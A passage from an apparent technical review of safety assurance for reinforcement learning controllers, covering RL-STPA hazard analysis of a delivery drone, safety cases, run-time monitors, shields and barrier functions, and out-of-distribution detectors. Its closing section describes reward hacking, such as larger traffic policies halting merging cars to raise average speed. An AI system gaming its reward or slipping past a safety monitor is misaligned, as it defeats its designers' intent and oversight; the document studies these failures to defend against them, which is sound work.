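The team splits the mission into subtasks instead of drawing a control structure. It can divide the mission by time, group states in which the network shows similar activation patterns, or ask experts how to divide it. Senczyszyn and colleagues examined successful missions and found three phases: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. The agent still trains on the whole mission, because useful strategies may depend on several phases, but the evaluators test each phase separately.

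This makes the analysis manageable but leaves two gaps. A team that studies only successful missions may never define a phase in which the drone recovers from a near-crash or gives up and turns back, because successful missions contain no such phase. Testing phases separately also leaves out the transitions between them. In the avoidance test, the drone starts at a fixed distance from the tree, but on a real mission its speed and heading on arrival would depend on the previous phase.

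For each phase the team then looks for four kinds of unsafe action. For obstacle avoidance they are:

| Kind of unsafe action | What the drone does | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Takes no avoiding action as it approaches an obstacle | Too close to the obstacle |
| In the wrong context | Swerves when there is no obstacle | No recovery from an excessive manoeuvre |
| Badly timed | Reacts too late to pass safely | Too close to the obstacle |
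| Stopped too soon or too weak | Turns, but not enough to keep its distance | Too close to the obstacle |

In ordinary STPA, the last kind covers how long an action lasts. Senczyszyn and colleagues also use it for actions of the wrong strength, which makes sense for a policy that can get the amount slightly wrong at every step.

To find out when these actions occur, the team disturbs the simulation and watches what happens, which Senczyszyn and colleagues call perturbation testing. They propose adding sensor noise, hiding up to half the field of view, delaying observations by up to five frames, making the motors respond late or erratically, and varying the wind, fog and moving obstacles. Testing every combination of these eight quantities at five levels each would require almost 8 million flights (390,625 combinations at 20 flights each). The team therefore has to sample the combinations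 that look most dangerous, which brings back some of the guesswork the method was meant to avoid.

The team can respond to the findings by restricting the conditions in which the policy may operate or by changing the training. If a drone lands badly in wind, the team might train it with more wind, penalize it for touching down too fast, or strengthen the wind gradually over the course of training. After any change in training, the team tests the new policy on the subtasks again.

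### The drone study

Senczyszyn and colleagues trained the drone for 20 million time steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses an actor and a critic, as the delivery vehicle's algorithm did. They report results for obstacle avoidance only, with 20 flights in each condition:

| Obstacle | Wind | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One tree | None | 100% |
| One tree | 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| One tree | 4.5 m/s | 95% |
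| One tree | 9 m/s | 55% |
| One tree | 18 m/s | 40% |
| Cluster of three trees | None | 90% |

Twenty flights is a small sample (even after a perfect score, the true failure rate could be above 10%), but the fall from 95% to 55% is too large to dismiss as chance. Testing only in still air with one tree would have produced a perfect score. The recorded flight paths also showed why the drone failed. It turned too weakly near the cluster, and sometimes too weakly and sometimes too strongly in the 9 m/s wind.

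These results support the method better than they support the conclusion about the drone. Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the policy is safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 m/s, around obstacles that do not vary in size. One flight in 20 failed at that wind speed. More seriously, the drone came closer than 0.25 metres to the tree even in still air, which they discount because all 20 flights in still air succeeded.

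By Senczyszyn and colleagues' own definitions, it should have counted. Their first listed hazard is coming too close to an obstacle, and their first constraint is to stay 0.25 metres away. STPA is a worst-case method, so a hazard remains a hazard even when luck or good weather prevents a crash. The policy broke its main safety constraint in the easiest condition tested. They evidently regarded this as a fault, because they later changed the reward function to penalise it.

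Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025) gave a different account in their earlier slides from September, *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*. There they state that the drone maintained the minimum separation in the baseline condition. They also label the 55% result "heavy wind", whereas the paper reports 55% for medium wind and 40% for heavy wind. The two accounts may describe different training runs, or one of them may contain mistakes.

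A table of closest approaches would settle the matter, but neither source gives any distances. The paper even defines a suitable measure:

penalty = −5 · (d_thresh − d_lidar) / d_thresh

Here d_thresh is the required distance and d_lidar is the distance the drone's laser scanner measures. With a threshold of 0.25 metres, a drone that passes at 0.20 metres scores −1 and one that passes at 0.05 metres scores −4. An assessor would want these scores for every flight, because both passes count the same in a success rate.

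The proposed operating limits also exclude much of the mission, because the drone must deliver packages in a forest, where trees vary in size and grow in clusters. The drone's listed sensors do not include one for wind, so an operator would need some other way to know when the wind reached the 4.5 m/s limit.

Developers can also improve the policy instead of setting tight limits. Senczyszyn and colleagues added training stages of 3 million steps at each wind level, along with the new penalty for close approaches. They omitted the results from the paper for lack of space, but according to the slides, wind training raised the success rate from 55% to 95%. This is the best evidence that the feedback loop works, but the slides do not give the number of flights, the separation the retrained drone kept or its performance among three trees. Training can improve one behaviour and damage another,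 so developers need to repeat the old tests along with the new ones.

### A place in a qualification process

RL-STPA was never meant to carry a safety case alone. In the slides by Senczyszyn and colleagues, it supplies the hazard analysis for a seven-step process that would qualify an RL agent for use:

1. Set the requirements for the learned component.
2. Implement the algorithm and the simulation environment.
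3. Write the reward and cost functions and the safety requirements.
4. Train the agent.
5. Evaluate and validate it.
6. Compare the trained agents and qualify one.
7. Integrate it into the system and use it.

Developers repeat the process for each candidate algorithm, and experience in use leads to new requirements. RL-STPA can contribute most at step 5, where it exposes unsafe behaviour. Its findings feed back into the reward function in step 3 and the training in step 4.

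Requirements still precede training in this process, so this view is closer to AMLAS-RL than the slogan "train first" suggests. The two differ more in why a team would return to an earlier step. In AMLAS-RL the main reason is a failed requirement, while RL-STPA encourages a team to return for a problem that no requirement covered. The slides contain no criteria for qualification at step 6. The US Army funded the work under a contract on machine learning in armaments, where an official would need to know what failure rate is acceptable and who decides.

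### Questions in place of claims

A team that searches its own policy for faults may not search very hard. A conventional safety case can make this worse, because its author starts with the claim that the system is safe and then collects evidence to support it. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber Physical System* proposes the SAFE-RL framework to counter this confirmation bias. Katherine Dearstyne and three colleagues at the University of Notre Dame kept the hierarchy of Goal Structuring Notation but replaced its claims with questions. They support the point about bias by citing a paper co-written by Leveson, who also developed STPA.

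The framework's three goals are readiness for the real world, management of risk, and human control. These goals have ten subgoals, with 17 questions in all. The questions are labelled for robustness, generalisability, safety and transparency, and the labels total 27 because some questions carry more than one. A user must support each answer by choosing from listed kinds of evidence or writing a justification.

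Three people tried it, each on their own RL project. Two were co-authors, one working on separation between small drones and the other on drones' batteries and routes. The third was an outside expert working on small autonomous ground vehicles. One question was whether the system could detect unfamiliar states or adversarial situations.

The first co-author answered yes, and proposed an alarm for values outside set limits together with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual an observation is compared with the training data:

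D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the new observation, μ is the average of the training observations and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each quantity varies and which quantities vary together. For example, a high speed and a nearby obstacle may each be common, but if the combination is rare, it produces a large distance. The answer did not address a weakness of this measure in RL. An agent learns partly by crashing, so the moments before a crash may be common in its training data. A small distance shows that the agent has been in similar states, but not that it handled them well.

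The second co-author wrote "I don't have a complete answer for this", and then assumed the drone would already have some anomaly detection on board. The outside expert answered yes, but described only how to detect an adversary and did not address the unfamiliar states.

The question clearly worked as intended for the second co-author. Given a standard claim that "the system detects unfamiliar states", the same person might have looked only for supporting evidence. But the published table still marks that answer with a tick beside the question mark, and someone writing a safety case could easily mistake the assumed detector for a real one.

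Another question was whether a human overseer could see the factors most important to safety. Both drone developers described displays of proposed paths and warnings. The outside expert answered "N/A", because the deployed vehicles had no overseer apart from the people training them. A safety case ought to discuss that answer further, since the absence of an overseer is itself a reason for concern.

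Dearstyne and colleagues' published examples describe mechanisms, several of which are still only planned, and include no tests of them. The questions are also the same for every project, so they can prompt a team to investigate a policy but can't show how that policy fails. RL-STPA could provide evidence for the answers.

### A safety case written after the fact

Some teams will have to start from a trained policy because it already exists when someone asks for a safety case. Sivakumar (2024), in *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems*, wrote one in this situation at York University in Toronto (not the University of York). The system was a Quanser QCar, a scale-model self-driving car with a laser scanner. Its policy had to drive it across a four-way junction without traffic lights, among up to three other cars.

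The policy described in Yuan (2024), *Intelligent Decision Making for Autonomous Driving in Dynamic Interactive Environments*, draws on level-k reasoning, in which a level-1 driver assumes that everyone else follows simple fixed behaviour, and a level-2 driver assumes that everyone else is at level 1. Training produced a cautious level-1 policy and an aggressive level-2 policy, and an adaptive policy combines the two.

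Sivakumar began with the hazard analysis that the car industry's standard ISO 26262 requires. This analysis combines the car's functions with possible malfunctions and driving situations, and rates each combination by severity, exposure and controllability. The resulting safety goals were to prevent unintended acceleration and collisions with other vehicles. Sivakumar then applied AMLAS stages 1, 2 and 6, producing ten documents and three arguments. The other three stages seemed unnecessary because data generation, training and testing had already finished.

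This is the weakest decision in the case. Sivakumar does not discuss lost evidence, but comparing the skipped stages with Yuan's records gives some idea of what remained:

| Skipped stage | Evidence AMLAS asks for | What a team could still obtain |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Data management | Data requirements, the data and a log of their generation | A description of the simulator, but a record of the states visited in training only if someone had saved it |
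| 4. Model learning | A development log and internal test results | Yuan's training settings, reward function and simulated tests, but the reasons for choices only where Yuan wrote them down |
| 5. Verification | Independent test results and a log | All of it, since new testers can run the finished policy in the simulator |

Verification was therefore the easiest of the three to recover. A fresh team could have written new tests without involving the developers. It could also have used perturbation testing to look for unsafe behaviour. The hazard analysis did not do this because it was based on the car's functions rather than on recorded drives.

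Hawkins and colleagues intended requirements to be set before training, which was no longer possible for this policy. Sivakumar required the adaptive policy to avoid collisions at least 96% of the time, and Yuan had already measured a success rate of 96.2% in 1,000 simulated tests. Whether or not Sivakumar chose the threshold with that result in mind, an assessor can't treat the requirement as a test the policy might have failed.

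The limit is also too weak for its purpose. Yuan counted a crossing as successful if it ended without a collision or a deadlock. Nearly all the failures were deadlocks, and only 0.3% of the tests ended in a collision. A policy that never got into a deadlock could crash in 4% of its crossings, about 13 times as often, and still reach a 96% success rate.

A second requirement was that the policy's success rate be at least 2% better than a rival controller's. Yuan gives the rival's rate as 94% to 95%. The policy's advantage is therefore between 1.2 and 2.2 percentage points, and it may not meet the requirement. The comparison is also rough, since Yuan notes that the rival's developers had studied a simpler encounter between two cars.

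Sivakumar cites Yuan's hardware demonstration, in which four cars crossed the junction safely in four scenarios, as evidence of performance and robustness. Four runs can't establish a 96% success rate. Also, the cars used the level-1 and level-2 policies, although the requirements concern the adaptive policy. The existing 1,000 simulated tests would have been much better evidence.

### What each approach misses

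AMLAS-RL gives a team little guidance on where to look for problems. The phases, unsafe actions and disturbances in RL-STPA would give AMLAS-RL's verifiers a systematic way to choose tests. For instance, a list of disturbances would have prompted them to test the delivery vehicle with a failed range sensor.

RL-STPA lacks most of what would turn a search for hazards into a safety case. In the drone study, the people who trained the policy also tested it, no one had set an acceptable failure rate, and the analysis assumed that the simulator was accurate. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that perturbation tests can miss rare failures. A team that has finished its own search can easily assume that it has found every hazard, and an independent verifier is one protection against that mistake.

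The two are compatible, because Imrie and colleagues already let developers return to earlier stages. The drone's developers could list the hazards in stage 1 and set a limit in stage 2 on how often the drone may come within 0.25 metres of a tree. During stage 4 they would run RL-STPA on each candidate, discover the trouble with wind and retrain. If they found a danger that no requirement covered, they would go back to stage 2 and add a requirement for it.

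But the same loop also lets a team relax a requirement it can't meet. When the drone fails in a 9 m/s wind, restricting it to 4.5 m/s is a legitimate safety measure only if the mission can tolerate the restriction. Any change that loosens the original requirements should therefore need approval from the people who set them, and the safety case should record the failed test that prompted it. For stage 5, the independent team would need its own disturbance, such as a crosswind among a cluster of trees.

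## The view that a separate safety layer should carry the case

AMLAS-RL and RL-STPA both require a team to show something about the learned policy. Supporters of run-time assurance prefer to prove a much simpler mechanism that can override the policy, instead of proving the policy itself. If a monitor blocks every action that could lead to a collision, the argument about collisions can rest on the monitor, however badly the policy behaves.

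Some fighter jets already carry such a mechanism, which overrides a human pilot instead of a learned policy. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a hard turn, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) use this incident to introduce the approach, and they think it could also keep neural networks within safe limits.

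A separate safety monitor is attractive mainly because it is easier to verify than the policy, since it only has to prevent the accident and need not do the job well. The team also doesn't have to verify the monitor again whenever the policy is retrained. But Hobbs and colleagues want the safety layer to add to the confidence a team already has in its main controller, not replace it. They also advise against adding a layer where a simple controller would meet the requirements, because the extra parts cost money, can fail and give attackers more targets.

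### Propose, check, override

At each step, the policy proposes an action and the monitor predicts where it would lead. If the result is acceptable, the action goes through unchanged. Otherwise a backup controller takes over. In the F-16, the backup is a single manoeuvre that pilots know from their training. In a ground vehicle, it could be braking.

The monitor has to keep the system in states from which the backup can still prevent a failure, not just check that nothing has gone wrong yet. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything, but it can no longer stop.

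Suppose a delivery vehicle is heading for a wall at 2 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s². Its stopping distance is

v² / 2a = 2² / (2 × 1) = 2 m

If the brakes take 0.1 seconds to respond, the vehicle covers another 0.2 metres first, so it needs 2.2 metres. The monitor therefore blocks any action that would leave less than that at this speed. With a decision every 0.1 seconds, it works like this:

- At 2.5 metres, the policy proposes to keep going at 2 m/s. That would leave 2.3 metres, so the monitor allows it.
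- At 2.5 metres, the policy proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s² instead. That would also leave about 2.3 metres, but at 2.1 m/s the vehicle would need about 2.4 metres to stop, so the monitor blocks it.
- At 2.3 metres, the policy again proposes to keep going. That would leave 2.1 metres, so the backup brakes and the vehicle stops 0.1 metres from the wall.

For more complicated systems, there may be no formula for the stopping distance. The monitor can then simulate the backup from the state the proposed action would lead to, provided the simulation runs long enough. A vehicle 1.6 metres from the wall at 2 m/s would travel only 1.5 metres in its first second of braking. A monitor that simulated only that second would detect no collision, although the vehicle could not stop in time.

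### Control barrier functions

Sudden switches to full braking are uncomfortable for passengers and wear out machinery. A control barrier function allows a more gradual response. Engineers choose a function h that is positive inside the set of safe states and zero at its edge. For the vehicle, ignoring the delay in the brakes, they can use

h = 2d − v²

where d is the distance to the wall. At 2 m/s, h reaches zero at exactly 2 metres. An action u is acceptable if it satisfies

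ḣ + α(h) ≥ 0

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes under that action, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the edge, α(h) is large, so the vehicle may use up its margin quickly. At the edge it is zero, so no action may reduce h any further. If u is the vehicle's acceleration, between −1 and 1 m/s², the condition becomes

−2v(1 + u) + α(2d − v²) ≥ 0

With the simplest choice, α(h) = h, the limits at 2 m/s are:

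| Distance to the wall | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|
| 6 m | 1 m/s² (no restriction) |
| 4 m | 0 (the vehicle may hold its speed) |
| 3 m | −0.5 m/s² (it must brake at half strength) |
| 2 m | −1 m/s² (it must brake fully) |

A filter then applies the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed. If the policy proposes full acceleration at 3 metres, the vehicle brakes at 0.5 m/s². In simulations of a similar car and wall, Hobbs and colleagues found that barrier filters intervened more smoothly than filters that switch to the backup, and were slightly more cautious.

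Finding h is the hard part. Distance alone does not work because its rate of change is −v, which does not depend on u, so the filter could not use the condition to choose between values of u. For systems with many variables, engineers may only be able to find an h that rules out many safe states.

### Shields computed from a model

Where the states and actions are few enough to list, a computer can work out the permitted actions in advance. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, describe a method that does this in five steps:

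1. Model the environment as a Markov decision process.
2. Write the safety rule as an automaton, a small machine that follows events and enters a failure state when the agent breaks the rule. In the video game Seaquest, for example, one rule requires the agent's submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The automaton for this rule has 31 states, which let it keep count.
3. Combine the two, so that each state records both the situation in the environment and the state of the automaton.
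4. For every combined state and action, calculate the probability of ever reaching failure if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible.
5. Permit the actions whose probability is below a limit. If the agent proposes any other action, replace it with one from a backup policy.

Step 4 uses probabilistic model checking, as the verification of the delivery vehicle did. But here the model leaves the choice of action open, because the aim is to find out which actions any policy is allowed to take.

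If the total risk over a 100-step episode must stay below 1%, splitting it equally limits each action to a risk below 0.01%. Goodall and Belardinelli consider this too conservative, so they keep a running budget and deduct only the immediate risk of each step. The budget still limits the probability of a violation over the whole episode, whereas constrained RL usually limits only an average cost.

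The guarantee depends on what the team knows about the environment. With exact transition probabilities, it holds from the first step of training. Without them, the agent can estimate the probabilities from experience, but the number of times it must try every action in every state grows with

(H / ε)² × |S|

where H is the number of steps the shield looks ahead, ε is the tolerance for risk and |S| is the number of states. For ten steps and a tolerance of 1%, the squared term alone is a million. Those attempts include the dangerous actions, so outside a simulator the agent would have to do a great deal of harm before the guarantee applied. The method can also learn the risk directly, without a model, but that guarantee holds only once learning has converged.

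Goodall and Belardinelli compared their method with a rival called ProbShield on four small tasks. Both had the exact model:

| Task | Required probability of safety | RECREG | ProbShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | 0.951 | 0.990 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.000 | 0.978 |
| Colour bomb | 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.985 |
| Mini Pac-Man | 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.993 |

RECREG earned the higher reward on all four tasks, but each method narrowly missed the requirement on one. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute these misses to empirical error. That is plausible if each figure comes from about 1,000 episodes, as in their main experiments, because chance could then produce shortfalls of this size. An assessor should still ask for more episodes, because a programming error could also make a system fall short of a proven guarantee.

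The exact model is available in these tasks because a programmer wrote the environment, but nobody has an exact model of a road. For Seaquest and a simulated robot, Goodall and Belardinelli used a neural network trained to predict the environment. Their guarantee then applies only if the predictions are accurate enough, and a safety case would need separate evidence for that.

### What the safety case has to show

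A proof about the monitor covers a mathematical description of the vehicle. To apply it to the real vehicle, the safety case has to support four claims:

- The model is right. If a wet floor halves the braking, the vehicle needs 4.2 metres to stop instead of 2.2. A monitor that assumes a dry floor would let it get within 2.2 metres at 2 m/s, and it would hit the wall at about 1.4 m/s.
- The layer measures the state well enough. If the speed sensor reads 2 m/s when the true speed is 2.2 m/s, the vehicle needs about 2.6 metres. And if the policy and the layer share a sensor, one fault can mislead both.
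- The backup works from every state where the monitor may call it. A car can brake to a halt, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its backup might have to end in a circle that it can fly safely.
- Overriding the policy creates no new hazard. A car that brakes without warning may cause the driver behind to crash into it.

Engineers can allow for errors in the model by adding a disturbance, such as a range of friction values, and requiring the vehicle to stay safe across the whole range. They then have to justify the range. The proof may not apply if the range is too narrow, but widening it too far will make the layer keep interrupting safe actions.

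The designers of Auto GCAS took the last claim seriously. Hobbs and colleagues report that the requirements were, in order, "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions". For instance, the system must not start a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling. One pilot thought a single false activation would probably make pilots switch it off. Safety layers can also conflict with each other. An aircraft that climbs to avoid the ground may leave the airspace that another layer is supposed to keep it in.

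Developers also have to verify the safety layer, which is a good reason to keep it simple. They can verify the monitor, the switch and the backup separately, as long as they check that each proof's assumptions about the other parts are true. The backup may not need its own proof if the monitor checks the escape plans it proposes and the vehicle can follow the last plan that passed when the backup fails to find a new one.

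The record of Auto GCAS is encouraging, but human pilots rarely need it. An RL policy trained to save time might drive close to the limit on every trip. Hobbs and colleagues mention a reliability of 98% for Auto GCAS without defining it. If this means the system works 98 times out of 100, it will probably work for a pilot who needs it once, but it would fail about twice a day with a policy that triggers it 100 times a day. The safety case should therefore state how often the policy triggers the safety layer, and a high rate is a reason to retrain the policy.

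### Adding or removing the layer after training

Developers can also use a shield during training to prevent some of the harm that exploration would cause. What the policy learns then depends on how the algorithm treats a blocked action, such as when the policy proposes to accelerate towards a wall and the shield brakes instead.

If the algorithm credits the result to the proposal, the policy learns that accelerating towards the wall is harmless. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore advises training the critic, the network that estimates future reward, on the action the vehicle actually executed. But the critic then learns only about braking, so it may keep overestimating the value of accelerating, and the policy may keep proposing it. Goodall and Belardinelli deal with this by also giving every blocked action a value of zero, the lowest possible value in their setting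 because they assume rewards are never negative.

Even with this correction, a policy trained with a layer may be unsafe without one, because the guarantee covers the policy and the shield only together. This matters even if nobody plans to remove the layer. Auto GCAS, for example, must not act when a subsystem it relies on has failed. A conscious pilot can keep flying, but an RL policy would lose its protection just when it might be receiving bad data. The safety case for an RL system has to specify what happens then, such as a stop that does not rely on the failed part.

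Adding a layer to a policy that trained without one is safer. The proof by Goodall and Belardinelli holds for any policy, provided the backup is safe enough from the starting states. But performance may suffer, because braking may leave the vehicle in a position it seldom encountered in training, where the policy keeps proposing the same blocked action. The simulated delivery vehicle, which uses a unit of energy at every step, would sit there until its battery ran out. Its developers would need to repeat the tests of its 60% success rate with the layer switched on.

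### Hazards nobody foresaw

Critics object that a safety layer can stop only the hazards its designers thought of, a point Senczyszyn and colleagues make against shields. On the delivery vehicle, a collision monitor would not stop a policy from driving everywhere in reverse and damaging the goods. It would also do nothing for the third of vehicles that ran out of energy, and it might cause more to run out by stopping vehicles more often.

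One reply is that designers need to foresee only the accident, not its causes. They can build a monitor that keeps the forest drone 0.25 metres from every tree without knowing that the policy turns too weakly in wind. This reply works for the policy's mistakes, but it fails when the same cause also affects the backup. A 9 m/s wind would also push the drone during its escape manoeuvre, so a monitor designed for still air would intervene too late.

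Another reply is to search for hazards in the layer as well as the policy, and to restrict where the system operates. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) does this for a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash. An RL autopilot would bring one aircraft into formation with another flown by a human pilot. A barrier filter would prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside the test area. The test aircraft also has separate limits that switch off the experimental controls, and a safety pilot on board could take over at any time. The flights would take place only in daylight and good visibility, with no other traffic nearby except a plane taking photographs.

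Such an analysis helps a team plan a test, but it doesn't measure how well the layer works. In this plan, the safety pilot and the restrictions provide most of the protection against surprises. If unexpected traffic approaches, for example, the pilot takes control. A delivery drone would have no pilot on board, and its operator could not assume the airspace was empty.

Engineers could also add a detector that recognises unfamiliar situations and triggers the backup, even if nobody knows what might go wrong. *Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on a simulated robot arm that moves a box to a target. The trained policy succeeded in 99 of 100 normal attempts, with no accidents. The researchers then changed the task in five ways and counted an accident whenever the box fell to the floor or dropped more than 10 centimetres onto the table. They also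 replayed each accident to see whether freezing the arm earlier would have prevented it.

| Change | Accidents in 100 attempts | Preventable by freezing the arm | Accidents with a warning in time (best of three detectors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 52 | 51 | 98% |
| Box 20 times heavier | 30 | 30 | 43% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 36 | 32 | 81% |
| Box near the edge of the table | 12 | 11 | 92% |
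| Box moving across the table | 68 | 27 | 32% |

All three detectors scored well on the usual measure, AUROC, at about 0.9. This is the probability that a detector rates a random step from a changed task as more unusual than a random step from the normal one. But on average they gave a warning in time for only 52% to 65% of accidents, and they raised an alarm in 81% to 85% of the cases that didn't need one. In many of those cases the situation really was unfamiliar, but the policy could handle it, as it did in most attempts with a box near the edge of the table.

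A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but delay some warnings even further. Haider and colleagues set theirs so that 99% of normal steps would pass. That is still not very strict for a long task. If each of 50 independent steps had a 1% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of normal attempts would include at least one.

The backup also limits how useful the detector can be. With the moving box, freezing the arm could have prevented only 27 of the 68 accidents, presumably because the box kept sliding towards the edge. A safety case for a detector therefore needs evidence that the detector warns early enough for the particular backup to work, which an AUROC score does not provide.

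Haider and colleagues acknowledge that their five changes were no longer truly unknown once they had chosen them. The results also suggest that designers have to anticipate what kind of change a detector should look for, though they may not have to foresee the exact event. A detector that compared single states with the training data gave a timely warning for 92% of the accidents near the edge of the table, where the box's position was unusual, but for only 10% of those with the heavy box, because the weight does not appear in any single observation. For the heavy box, a detector that predicted how the arm and box should move reached 43%.

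## Can a reward function express a safety requirement?

The easiest way to include a safety requirement is to put it in the reward function. If the delivery vehicle loses points for every step it spends in an unsafe zone, training discourages it from being there, and the developers don't need a monitor or backup controller. Many developers rely on such penalties. Others want the team to state the requirement separately, as a limit, and to check it with measurements that don't involve the reward.

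Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, treat the choice of rewards and costs as a safety decision. If the penalties are too protective, the system may do too little to be useful, and if they are too liberal, the risk increases. Bragg and Habli leave open how to find the right penalty size.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) makes the best argument for using the reward. A car has to balance journey time, fuel, comfort and crashes, and to combine them into a single score, its designers must decide how much each one matters. With the right weights, rewarding fuel savings would hardly affect the number of collisions, because avoiding a collision is worth far more than the fuel. But a weighted score lets gains in one outcome offset losses in another, and many safety requirements are limits that must hold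 regardless of such gains.

### Pricing the delivery vehicle's journey

Imrie and colleagues give the vehicle's reward at each step as

Rₜ = rₜ − cₜ, where rₜ = β·(Dₜ₋₁ − Dₜ)

Here Dₜ is the distance to the destination, and cₜ is meant to subtract 0.1 points for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. β acts as a scale factor, though the paper calls it a discount factor and gives no value for it.

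If we ignore discounting, the progress rewards add up to β·(D₀ − D_T), because every intermediate distance appears once with a plus and once with a minus, leaving only the first and last. One advantage of this design is that a vehicle gets no net reward for driving in circles, since it loses as the distance grows whatever it gained as the distance shrank.

For a destination 2 metres away, the totals are:

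| Journey | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives without entering an unsafe zone | 2 | 20 |
| Arrives after 20 steps in unsafe zones | 0 | 18 |
| Stops 0.1 metres short, no unsafe steps | 1.9 | 19 |
| Crashes halfway, no unsafe steps | −9 | 0 |
| Stays parked outside the zones | 0 | 0 |

With β = 1, 20 unsafe steps cancel all the points for the journey. With β = 10, they cancel a tenth of them, and the vehicle could spend 100 steps in unsafe zones and still keep half its points. The formula doesn't include the requirement's limit of 20 steps, so with β = 10 the penalty for the 21st unsafe step is 0.1 points, the same as for the first.

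The formula also contains no bonus for arriving. A vehicle that stops 10 centimetres short keeps 95% of the points, although its mission has failed. This may partly explain why about a third of the vehicles ran out of energy in testing, and the developers could find out by checking where those vehicles stopped.

The sign error mentioned earlier is a separate problem. Subtracting a cₜ of −10 adds 10 points for a collision. With β = 1, a vehicle that crashed halfway would earn 11 points, compared with 2 for one that arrived safely. Sitting in an unsafe zone for all 500 steps of a training episode would earn 50. An agent trained on this formula should have learned to seek out unsafe zones, but the trained policy spent only about 16 steps per mission in them. Its successes also accumulated much faster than its collisions during training. The code therefore almost certainly applies the penalties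 with the correct sign, though an assessor would want to see the code. Developers can catch this kind of mistake by running the reward function on one recorded crash and checking that the score is negative.

### What counts as reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. They compare a true reward function, which captures what the designers want, with a proxy, which is the one the agent trains on. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under the two functions. The pair is hackable, within a given set of policies and a given environment, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

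J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, moving from one policy to the other can raise the proxy and lower the true reward.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, so the proxy and the owner's reward form a hackable pair. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, it never reverses the owner's ranking, even though it ignores the kitchen. Leaving something out of the proxy is therefore sometimes harmless, but it is hard to tell when.

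When policies may act at random, optimising a proxy reward in place of the true one is almost never harmless. Skalse and colleagues call a pair of reward functions unhackable if a change of policy that raises expected return under one never lowers it under the other. They prove that, unless one of the functions gives every policy the same expected return, the pair is unhackable only when both rank all policies identically. This is because expected return is a sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state, weighted by the reward. If the two sets of weights differ by more than scale, some small change in behaviour will usually raise one sum and lower the other. Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy does not help. Useful exceptions are possible only for narrower sets, such as a finite list of policies.

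A hackable reward does not necessarily lead to hacking, because training may never reach the bad policies. This definition of hackability is too strict to use as an acceptance test for a safety case, since nearly every practical reward would fail it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that it is strict. They think rewards learned from people are almost certainly hackable, so they recommend training on such rewards in a safe, controlled setting and validating the policy before deployment.

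*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes defining a hackable proxy reward by comparison with a reference policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the reference policy, and it is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy does. For example, higher average speed normally goes with shorter commutes, but a policy that maximises speed could still leave people with worse journeys than human drivers would.

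This definition at least gives a team something to try to prove. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) shows that, under its assumptions, the best policy for its corrected reward does no worse than the reference policy, so the corrected reward is not hackable in this sense. This improves on the 2022 result, but the guarantee covers only expected return. A policy could crash more often than the reference policy and still match its return if it earned enough extra reward for speed.

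### Hacking in traffic, medicine and published driving rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed rewards for simulated tasks in traffic control, COVID policy, blood glucose control and an Atari game. In five of the nine, more capable agents earned less true reward. In four of those five, the drop was sudden, as the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour.

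In one traffic task, cars had to merge onto a highway. The aim was a short average commute, but the reward measured average speed. Small neural networks learned to merge the cars with only slight disruption, while larger ones learned to stop the merging cars altogether. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the highway didn't have to slow down, but it left the passengers on the ramp stuck. In a safety case, test results for a small policy may therefore not apply to a larger one, even if the reward has not changed.

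Pan and colleagues found that hacking occurred in some cases even though the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, as they were in most of the cases studied. They also tried to detect hacking by comparing a policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. Each of the three detectors they report scored under 60% on at least one task, compared with 50% for guessing.

These experiments are better evidence about proxies in general than about physical safety. None of the five failures involved an increase in injuries or illness. In the glucose task, the reward tracked medical risk, and the larger policies reduced that risk. Pan and colleagues counted the result as a failure because the treatment cost more, a judgment that a patient might not share.

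Knox and colleagues examined the reward functions in 19 published papers on RL for driving. They could score simple journeys under nine of these functions. Seven of the nine gave a higher score to a car that crashed halfway to its destination than to one that stayed parked.

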